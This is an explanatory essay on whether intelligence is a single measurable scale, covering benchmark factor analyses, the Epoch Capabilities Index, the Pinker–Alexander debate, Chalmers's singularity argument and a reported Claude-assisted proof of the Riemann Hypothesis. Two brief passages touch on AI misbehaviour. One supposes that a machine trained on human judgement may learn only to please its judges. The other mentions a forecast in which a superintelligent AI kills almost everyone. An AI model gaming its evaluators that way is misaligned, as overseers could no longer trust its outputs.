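In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied a closely related method, principal component analysis, to the scores of about 80 publicly available models on standard benchmarks in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variance, and the first three together for about 97%. Alexander reports this as 80% of the variance "on any benchmark", which overstates the finding because the 80% applies to the whole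 set of benchmarks and the share can differ for a single one.

Other researchers have found similar figures. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one component accounted for 75% of the variance across eight kinds of task in a Danish-language evaluation. Its analysis of other Scandinavian and English collections also pointed to about one significant factor in each. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a larger sample of 156 models and ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The paper treats this as strong evidence for a general capability, but also as a defect of current testing, because so many benchmarks measure the same thing.

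Studies that allow for several factors usually find that more than one is useful. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning in data from only 29 language models. Comprehension explained 33% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, more than any other factor. It correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, so even the separate factors tended to rise together.

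*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports on 591 language models and 12 tests. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a statistical model with only one factor fitted badly, scoring 0.814 on a common index of fit for which researchers usually want at least 0.90. A statistical model that fitted acceptably had a general factor, accounting for 65.6% of the variance, and a weaker factor for specialist knowledge and for reading and writing. A large general factor is therefore compatible with real differences in what language models are good at. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI described one such difference in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). After general capability, the next pattern in the scores was that some models, most clearly Anthropic's Claude models, were strong at long tasks with software tools but weaker at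 vision and mathematics.

### Did everything rise because everything was bigger?

If a psychologist tested people aged 2 to 20, their scores in vocabulary, arithmetic and tying shoelaces would correlate strongly, mainly because the older ones would be better at all three. Psychologists remove this effect by comparing people of the same age. Most studies of AI systems mix small models with large ones and old with new, so the general factor they find may largely measure how much computing power and data went into each model.

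The comprehension factor in the 29-model study correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of similar models, the leading component in their analysis rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

How much of the correlation would remain among models of equal scale? Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.75 and each correlates with scale at r. The correlation that remains once scale is held constant is

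(0.75 − r²) / (1 − r²)

If r is 0.70, the remaining correlation is 0.51, which would still leave a substantial general factor. If r is 0.85, the remaining correlation is only 0.10. The answer therefore depends on measuring scale accurately, and parameter count is a poor measure, because a recent small model can outperform an older one many times its size. A better test would compare many models trained in the same year on equal budgets but with different data and methods. Such a set would be expensive to produce, and public leaderboards do not provide one. Many of the models they list are modified copies of a few originals, so a sample of several hundred contains less independent evidence than the same number of separately developed models would.

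This matters a great deal if people use the factor to claim they have found a single ability inside the models, but less if they only want to forecast the next generation. Abilities that rose together through scaling should keep doing so as long as scaling improves them all.

Scaling has not always improved all abilities together. In 2023 Ian McKenzie and colleagues published the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks at which larger models did worse, and for which they accepted eleven tasks. In one, a model had to end a famous quotation with a different word from the usual one, and larger models were more likely to recite the version they had memorised. Jason Wei and colleagues then tried the eleven tasks on still larger models. Performance kept falling on only four, while on six it fell at first and then recovered. Abilities therefore rise together more reliably over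 large increases in scale than over small ones.

Even a perfect general factor among machines would not place people on the same scale, because a factor summarises how the members of one group differ from one another. People who multiply quickly in their heads tend to do well on other tests, but a calculator does not. Comparing a machine with a person still requires testing both on the same tasks.

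### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index is the best-known attempt to turn these correlations into a single number. Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It resembles the item response models of psychometrics, with whole benchmarks in place of test questions. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

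C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73% when α is 0.1 and 95% when α is 0.3. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all known scores at once.

Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark. If an old model and a new one have no tests in common, a third model that shares some tests with each can link the two. This is useful because developers stop using a benchmark once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI then sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. These two numbers are arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than a score of 130.

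Alexander calls the index "a sort of IQ-type number for AI" and says that it closely matches people's impressions of how able the models are. But the index is not independent evidence for a single scale, because its equation would give each model only one C even if models had five unrelated abilities. In that case, the equation would predict the real scores badly. The evidence for a single scale is therefore how well the equation fits, and Epoch AI's own finding about Claude shows that some of the misfit follows a pattern.

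The spacing of models on Epoch AI's index also depends on its equation. The index has equal steps only if the S-shaped curve in that equation is the right one, and another rising curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay of December 2026, criticises Sam Altman for writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". It objects that this statement needs a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts, an assumption nobody has justified. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* raises a related objection to claims that intelligence grows exponentially. Even so, the index can show that one model scores higher than another across a stated set of benchmarks.

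### One model's uneven profile

An index also hides the differences within a single model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its results vary considerably with the kind of test and the way the testers ran it:

| Test | What it involves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Still puzzles with coloured grids | 98.5% |
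| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Unfamiliar interactive games without instructions | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup with OpenAI's features | The same kind of games | 99.9% |

The mathematics score comes from QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and the ARC-AGI-1 score comes from OpenAI's own launch page. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) published both results for the games in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Humans can solve all of these games, whereas most professional mathematicians would struggle with a single Tier 4 problem outside their field. So in the standard setup, the model did much better on the test that people find harder.

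The two results for the games come from the same model on the same day. They differ because of the harness, the software that passes input to the model and manages its record of earlier events. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, so the foundation uses its result, 62.7%, to compare them. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing long records, which almost eliminate the weakness.

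One could argue that the model had the ability all along and lacked only a good way to keep notes. One could also argue that people manage their own memories during a game, so a machine that needs special software to do so lacks part of the ability being tested. A company that wants the work done can use whichever setup performs best. Either way, a model's uneven abilities partly reflect the tools it is given, and engineers can sometimes remove a weakness without training a new model.

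### Pinker and Alexander

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that talk of one scale misunderstands what intelligence is. Pinker (2026) makes his case in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in the magazine *Quillette*, where he also declines Alexander's challenge to a public debate about the dangers of AI. He objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, clever humans and then superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism "good at solving some problems but not others", and is limited by what it can learn about the world through observation and experiment.

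The dispute about the scale is part of a larger one about extinction. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a much longer reply that November, opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In an earlier exchange with Pinker, which Richard Hanania published as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania asked whether debates about g had led people to assume one scale for every species and for machines.

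In a letter replying to Pinker's, Alexander says his argument requires nothing philosophically dubious. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that machines will at some point become more intelligent than humans. He also points to Pinker's record. In 2022, models could not reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to manage it and Pinker doubted it, but GPT-4 did it easily. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in September 2026 that Pinker admits he underestimated how capable language models would become.

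Alexander says the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. They are also better at planning and at keeping to a long task. He concludes that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 "in every way".

This claim means that one model is at least as good as another at every task, so it needs no common scale. It is nearly true for models as far apart as GPT-2 and GPT-6, but less reliable for neighbouring generations. In 2024 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight found that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, played far better chess than several newer and generally more capable models. Developers had improved the later models at many things without preserving this chess ability.

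Pinker's description of intelligence is compatible with most of this evidence. He sees the human brain as a collection of mechanisms, and van der Maas's model shows how such a collection can produce the correlations found among people's abilities. One collection of mechanisms can also beat another at every problem in a list. To block Alexander's conclusion, Pinker needs a reason to think that machines will stay weak at something people do well, and the observation that every mechanism has weaknesses does not provide one.

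Alexander calls this possibility "spikiness". He accepts that machines are currently better than people at many things and worse at others, but he argues that if they keep improving, they should eventually pass people even at what they do relatively badly. This follows only if *each* ability keeps improving until it reaches the human level, and a general factor describes abilities as a whole, not each one separately. If 19 out of 20 abilities rise steadily and one stays where it is, the general factor will still be large, but the machine will still do worse than people at the twentieth. Alexander also argues that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to level off at any particular point, but that argument is separate from the one about correlations.

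### Is human intelligence general?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. According to the paper, evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and people overlook other tasks because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. The paper says the chess champion Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant only because the rest of us are so bad at chess. An ordinary computer can run a program that beats him.

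Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. Hassabis calls brains "extremely general". He argues that they are general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the mathematical model of an all-purpose computer, and could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have unlimited time or memory, so even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they do not assume, it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems in practice.

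They are right that Hassabis's standard is generous, since a cheap laptop with unlimited time and memory also meets it, given the right program. But their chess example is about skill at one task rather than generality. Carlsen can also cook, drive and learn a language, and losing to a chess program doesn't affect how many different things he can learn. The two sides mostly disagree about whether to judge breadth against all computable problems or the ones that people encounter.

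Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It states that any two search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, provided that neither checks the same place twice. Suppose three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and a searcher may open two of them to try to find a 1. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. A searcher who always opens boxes 1 and 2 fails only when both contain 0, which happens in two of the eight cases. A searcher who opens box 3 first and uses its contents to choose the next box also fails in two. No strategy does better or worse, because across all eight cases, knowing what is in one box doesn't help predict what is in another.

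The tie depends on counting all eight cases equally. If boxes 1 and 2 always hold the same number, only four cases remain. Opening boxes 1 and 2 then succeeds in two of them, while opening boxes 1 and 3 succeeds in three. One method can therefore beat another by exploiting a pattern. The theorem correctly implies that no method is best for every conceivable problem, but most conceivable problems have no pattern to exploit. The real world is full of patterns, so one learner can be better than another across all the problems either will meet.

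Applying the no free lunch theorem directly to people would prove too much. The theorem implies that a Nobel laureate's way of searching, averaged over every possible problem, is no better than picking at random, yet nobody concludes that the laureate is no more capable than a random guesser. The theorem also doesn't count against Legg and Hutter's universal measure, because that measure gives simple environments more weight than complex ones, so different agents can have different averages. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the measure as not feasible. Their objection that no finite system could be strong in so many environments is better, but it is about resources and doesn't depend on the theorem.

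They argue separately from resources that a system that concentrates its limited energy on a few tasks should outperform one that also has to cover "additional unrelated tasks". This argument depends on the tasks being unrelated. If practice at programming also improves a model's reasoning, a broad system can gain from tasks that a specialist never practises. Such transfer between skills would produce the correlations between benchmarks, but so would scaling everything up at once.

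LeCun's position is compatible with machines surpassing people. If human abilities are a specialised set, a machine could exceed all of them and, like humans, still not be general in his sense. Goldfeder and colleagues propose that the field aim for a system that can *learn* to exceed humans at anything important they do.

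## The argument that nothing stops machines at the human level

Even without a single scale of intelligence, a machine could come to outperform people at everything they do. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out the standard argument that one will, in an article that shares its title, *The Singularity*, with Danaher's. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as the average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

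1. AI will exist within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, superintelligence will follow within decades.

He concludes that superintelligence will arrive within centuries, but he qualifies this conclusion and each premise with "absent defeaters". The first two premises could be true even if human engineers made every improvement, but the third requires machines that design better machines.

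A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, shortages of resources, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war could end the research, but people could also decide that they don't want such machines and outlaw them. He thinks the most likely defeaters are those in which people or machines choose not to go on. His conclusion is therefore that machines will surpass humans unless a defeater occurs, which gives no reason to think that a ban would fail. The Free Press Journal reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, regards the industry's belief that superintelligence is inevitable as lazy thinking, even though he considers the scientific problems of making AI more capable probably solved.

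The clause about defeaters also makes the argument less vulnerable to some objections. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2013), the philosopher Jesse Prinz objects that Chalmers's reasoning proves too much. If superintelligence is likely, Prinz argues, it probably exists already and is running our world as a simulation, and it will probably destroy us before we can build a rival. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers doubts that simulated people would pose much danger to their makers. But even if Prinz were right, our destruction would be a catastrophe, which Chalmers counts as a defeater.

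Shortages are harder to classify. If a human-level machine needed more electricity than the world can generate, one could say that people have the capacity to build it but lack the resources, which leaves the conclusion intact. One could also say that they lack the capacity, which makes the first premise false. Chalmers admits in a footnote that the line is blurry.

### Brains and evolution

A human brain is a physical object with human-level intelligence, so the laws of nature permit such objects. AI Impacts (2022), a project that studies the future of AI, points out that this argument is incomplete because no single brain can do every job that people do. If a brain can hold the training for only one career, a machine that could follow any career might have to be much larger and more expensive. The human species as a whole can do every job, each at the cost of one person's labour, so the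 argument can be completed by starting from the species instead of a single brain.

Something can be physically possible and still be beyond anyone's power to make on purpose. AI Impacts gives the example of a waterfall whose water moves exactly as the water at Niagara Falls did over the past ten minutes. Niagara has just produced this pattern, but no engineer could repeat it. AI Impacts sees no comparable obstacle to building an intelligent machine. That seems right, because an engineer would only have to build something that performs as well as a brain, not copy a particular brain down to its molecules.

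Chalmers's main argument for the first premise is that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour. Such an emulation would count as AI. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that no ordinary computer could do this, because the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a device that uses the same processes. The philosopher John Searle objects that an emulation might understand nothing, but Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. To block the argument, a critic would need to show that something nonphysical helps to drive the brain and that nobody can emulate it. Chalmers finds little evidence for that, although he doesn't consider the question settled.

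A more practical worry is that cost will limit the emulation of human thought in other materials. This is one of Kevin Kelly's five objections to superhuman AI, which the neuroscientist Erik Hoel endorses in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. The cost depends on how much detail the emulation needs. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a network of simplified neurons would need about 10^18 operations a second, roughly the speed of the fastest scientific supercomputers. Tracking the random behaviour of single molecules would take about 10^43.

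A wiring diagram is not enough to simulate a brain. In 1986 biologists published one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and decades later researchers were still trying to reproduce the worm's full range of behaviour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. In what he calls "seat-of-the-pants estimates", Chalmers allows one century for simulating cells and their connections, another for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

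Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom objected that evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. If intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered about the odds would still live on such a planet, so our own existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The intelligence of octopuses is better evidence because it evolved separately from ours, but it falls short of the ability to do science. Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument only a secondary role because he took this objection seriously.

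In 2010 Chalmers wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms and that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. The leading AI systems of 2026, which are neither emulated brains nor products of artificial evolution, can program, translate and prove theorems. They now support his first premise more directly than emulation or evolution does. AI Impacts argued in 2022 that if current methods already achieve part of what people can do, it would be surprising for the rest to need methods so different that nobody could ever find them.

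### Attempts to prove that it cannot happen

Some critics think mathematics rules out the first premise. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues claim to prove that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by training it on data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of how people behave in different situations and can use any machine learning method, including those not yet invented. She must find a program, within a length limit, that responds to new situations in a human-like way noticeably more often than chance.

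The proof compares her task with a known hard problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone receives a supply of questions with yes-or-no answers. Either a short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does appreciably better than tossing a coin, and the person must find out which. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her own task. She could apply it to these questions and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold, and if it didn't, the second would. She would then have a fast solution to a problem that computer scientists believe has none. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her method cannot exist.

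The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the mistake. The questions in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including patterns scrambled by encryption. Human behaviour is much more orderly, as when a chess player's moves obey the rules of chess. So a method could work on human behaviour and fail on the scrambled questions, but the proof only holds if it works on both.

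Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things computers already do. The mathematics does not require the data to be about people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition. The proof would then imply that no computer could feasibly learn to classify the photographs, but researchers trained one to do so in 2012. It would even imply that no computer could learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

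People can encrypt messages with pen and paper, so some of their behaviour really is scrambled, but this does not repair the proof. If the training data include a program for the encryption, the machine can use that program instead of working out the method from examples. If the encryption depends on a secret key that the machine never sees, the machine will fail, but so would a person who had never seen the key. Guerzhoy does not prove that machines *can* learn human behaviour, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But van Rooij and colleagues also use the proof to claim that AI systems built in the near term are "at best decoys", and that claim loses its support.

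Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that to build a machine with human intelligence, engineers would need a mathematical model of the brain and body that produce it. The brain and body form a complex system, whose parts and interactions change with its surroundings, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that no mathematics can model such a system well enough. They may be right that nobody will ever write down equations for a human being, but their premise that engineers need such equations is weak. The developers of language models had no equations for conversation, and shortly before the release of ChatGPT, Landgrebe and Smith argued that machines would not master human language. A defender could answer that current models imitate conversation without mastering it. But the question here is whether machines can match human performance, and they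 have come much closer to doing so than the argument implies is possible.

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, argued that ordinary computers can never produce superintelligence because they can never produce a machine of a mathematically more powerful class. Chalmers replied that superintelligence may not require a more powerful class. If human minds are equivalent to ordinary computer programs, then mice and Einstein belong to the same class, so intelligence can vary greatly within one class.

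### From the human level to above it

Chalmers supports his second premise with the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Engineers improve almost every program after its first version. If a learning algorithm produces human-level AI, they can probably refine the algorithm or train it for longer to get something better. Having children also creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't an extendible method, because doing it better doesn't produce geniuses.

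Emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because making a copy of an ordinary brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original. Chalmers's favoured argument for the first premise therefore doesn't lead directly to the second. He answers that emulated brains would help people find an extendible method, for example by letting researchers modify them and observe the effects. That seems plausible but adds a step that could fail. Machine learning avoids the problem, because the same method would support both premises.

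The second premise also covers a wider range of ability than it first appears to, from the average human to beyond the most intelligent one. In chess, machines took 30 years to cross a similar range. A program first beat a person in tournament play in 1967, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. That pace fits Chalmers's schedule, which allows decades for this step, but not forecasts in which machines pass the whole human range in a few weeks.

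AI Impacts, relying on Bostrom's figures, lists several physical advantages that could help machines surpass human intelligence. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock ticks about two billion times a second. Nerve signals travel at up to a few hundred metres a second, and light in an optical cable is about a million times faster. The skull and the body's energy supply limit the size of a brain, but a computer can fill a warehouse. Engineers can edit a machine, add memory to it, and copy everything it has learned to another machine in far less time than it takes to train a person.

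A computer clock ten million times faster than a neuron doesn't make thought ten million times faster, because a computer needs many operations to simulate one firing of one neuron, and billions of neurons work at the same time. Chalmers also stipulates that more speed alone is not more intelligence, so by his definition a faster emulation of an average person would not be AI+. Speed and copying can still increase what machines get done. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 AI agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Size is more relevant to the second premise, because larger neural networks trained on more data have usually performed better.

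One reason to expect a limit near the human level is that language models learn mainly from what people have written. A program that perfectly predicted human text would reproduce human mistakes along with human insights. But a model trained on many people can do better than each of them if they make different mistakes. Suppose three people each answer a question correctly 70% of the time and err independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

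0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784,

or about 78% of the time. Edwin Zhang and colleagues reported a similar effect in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at a level of about 1,500 when they made it choose its likeliest moves.

Averaging cannot produce an idea that nobody in the data had, but reinforcement learning can, because it rewards results instead of resemblance to people. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable score, though. A computer can check who won a game of Go or whether a program passes its tests, but not whether a peace plan is wise. Where human judgement provides the only score, a machine may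 learn only to please the judges. So human data might limit machines in some fields but not in others.

Hoel accepts something like the first premise but rejects superintelligence. He compares it to an organism fitter than every existing species in every environment. Such an organism would have to survive heat better than deep-sea vent bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas, but adapting it to one environment would make it worse in another. He concludes that intelligence involves similar trade-offs. In a later note, he wrote that he now expects human-equivalent "general" AI in his lifetime, though not the near-omniscient kind.

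Hoel's imaginary organism has to beat every species at its own speciality, but a machine only has to beat humans. A reader of his newsletter replied that trade-offs "don't stop humans being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems". The same reader compared intelligence to speed, noting that machines travel far faster than people even though nothing can travel faster than light. Trade-offs would stop machines at the human level only if people were already close to the best possible compromise. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had come close to such a limit so recently.

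### Extending the trends

None of these arguments gives a date, and most people who predict one rely on trends. In the best-known example, the law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil argues that each generation of technology helps people build the next, so progress compounds. His best evidence is that the amount of calculation a dollar buys has grown roughly exponentially since about 1900. Whenever one technology neared its limits, another replaced it, from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits.

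This is largely right as a history of computing, but Kurzweil also plots a list of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, with ever shorter gaps between them. The way people choose milestones can produce such a pattern. Suppose a historian picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million years ago and so on. Each gap will be a tenth of the one before, and history will seem to speed up towards the present. If a historian had done the same in 1500, history would have seemed to speed up towards 1500.

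Chalmers had another reason to doubt forecasts based on hardware. He thought the main obstacle was software. He was only partly right. Researchers did need new algorithms, but much of the progress since 2010 came from running them on far more computing power, which supports Kurzweil. Even so, a trend that has lasted a century continues only while people keep finding new technologies and paying for them.

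Alexander's argument needs no law of history. Alexander accepts that progress in AI will level off at some point, but says there is "no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point", including just below the human level. By default, then, one should expect the next generation of models to be better than the last. Two widely cited measures show what has happened so far:

| Model | Date | METR task horizon | Epoch index |
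|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

The research organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it has a 50% success rate. The horizons for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the two later ones from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The values on the Epoch index come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*.

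From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled at least eight times in three years. Eight more doublings would take it from 16 hours to about 4,100, or roughly two years of full-time work. But the measure has serious limits. It is based on tasks that a model completes only half the time, which is not good enough for most employers, and success at well-defined software tasks doesn't guarantee success at managing people. In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%. METR also considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can tell from this chart whether the trend continued through the rest of 2026. The Epoch index kept rising, by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, although a one-point gain doesn't always represent the same gain in capability.

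Scores on single benchmarks have risen even faster. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the first came from the original 50 problems and the second from a corrected set of 43. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the ARC Prize Foundation recorded a best score of 0.5% at launch in March 2026, 30.2% in July and 62.7% in September with its standard setup.

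Once a model gets nearly everything right on one of these tests, its score stops rising even if the model keeps improving, so a flat line near 100% is not evidence of a limit. ARC-AGI-3 cannot show machines surpassing people at solving its games, because people can already solve all of them. Other benchmarks are faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. Some of the apparent limits of earlier models therefore came from errors in the test.

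Skeptics reply that exponential growth usually turns out to be the beginning of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. The trouble is that the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, but has a ceiling of L:

x(t) = L / (1 + (L − 1) × 2^(−t))

After five years, the quantity is 31.0 if the ceiling is 1,000 and 32.0 if the ceiling is a million, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. After 15 years, the values are about 970 and 31,700. Therefore, neither a believer citing five good years nor a skeptic citing the general shape of S-curves can show whether a ceiling is nearby.

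The speed of aircraft followed something like an S-curve. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 50 km/h through the air, and in 1976 an American SR-71 reached about 3,530 km/h, still the record for a piloted jet. Engineers could have built faster aircraft, but almost nobody wanted to pay for them. The limit was therefore set by economics rather than by anything about birds, and it was about ten times the speed of a diving falcon.

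Cost could also slow AI down. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, 77% more than in the previous year. Four more years of such growth would bring that to about $7 trillion a year, nearly a quarter of current annual American output. Spending cannot keep growing at that rate for long. Progress that depends on that growth will slow unless chips or algorithms improve faster, but machines can still pass the human level at a slower pace.

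Alexander's argument is strongest for abilities at which machines are already close to people. If the ceiling on a machine ability could be anywhere above its present level, it is unlikely to fall within a narrow gap between machines and people, but it could more easily fall within a wide gap, where machines are far behind. To argue that machines will not surpass people in every important ability, a skeptic needs only one that levels off before it passes the human level.

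### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

Mathematical research was long a good candidate for such an ability. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann conjectured that certain zeros of what is now called the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. The conjecture implies a limit on how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Up to a trillion, for example, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes, off by only about 38,000.

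On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found in about six weeks of work with Claude, the company's AI model. Few people had expected it so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems. Anthropic had published a partial result by Claude in August, but according to ETV Bharat the company did not then expect Claude's methods to lead to a full proof.

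Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement released the next day, certifies the proof on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the Lean version of the conjecture. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly that conjecture and not an easier one. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, so a bug in one checker is unlikely to have let a mistake through.

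Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, checked all 175,187 files. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems also cover the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not every wider version of the hypothesis.

The proof is thus almost certainly correct, but mathematicians do not yet fully understand it. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, as of December, no journal had published a complete human-readable account and the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, though its president says the rules date from "a pre-AI era". According to Techno-Science's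 *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that learning from human text limits a machine to what people have already worked out. It also shows why we can infer little about a single problem from general results about difficulty. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) discusses theorems about how hard it is to find proofs. Even in a simple theory of whole numbers, the shortest proofs of some true statements grow doubly exponentially, roughly like 2^(2^n) for a statement of length n. No machine could write out the longest of these, but the Riemann Hypothesis turned out to have a proof that a computer can check in a day. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is less affected, because a formal proof is much tidier than a conversation or a society.

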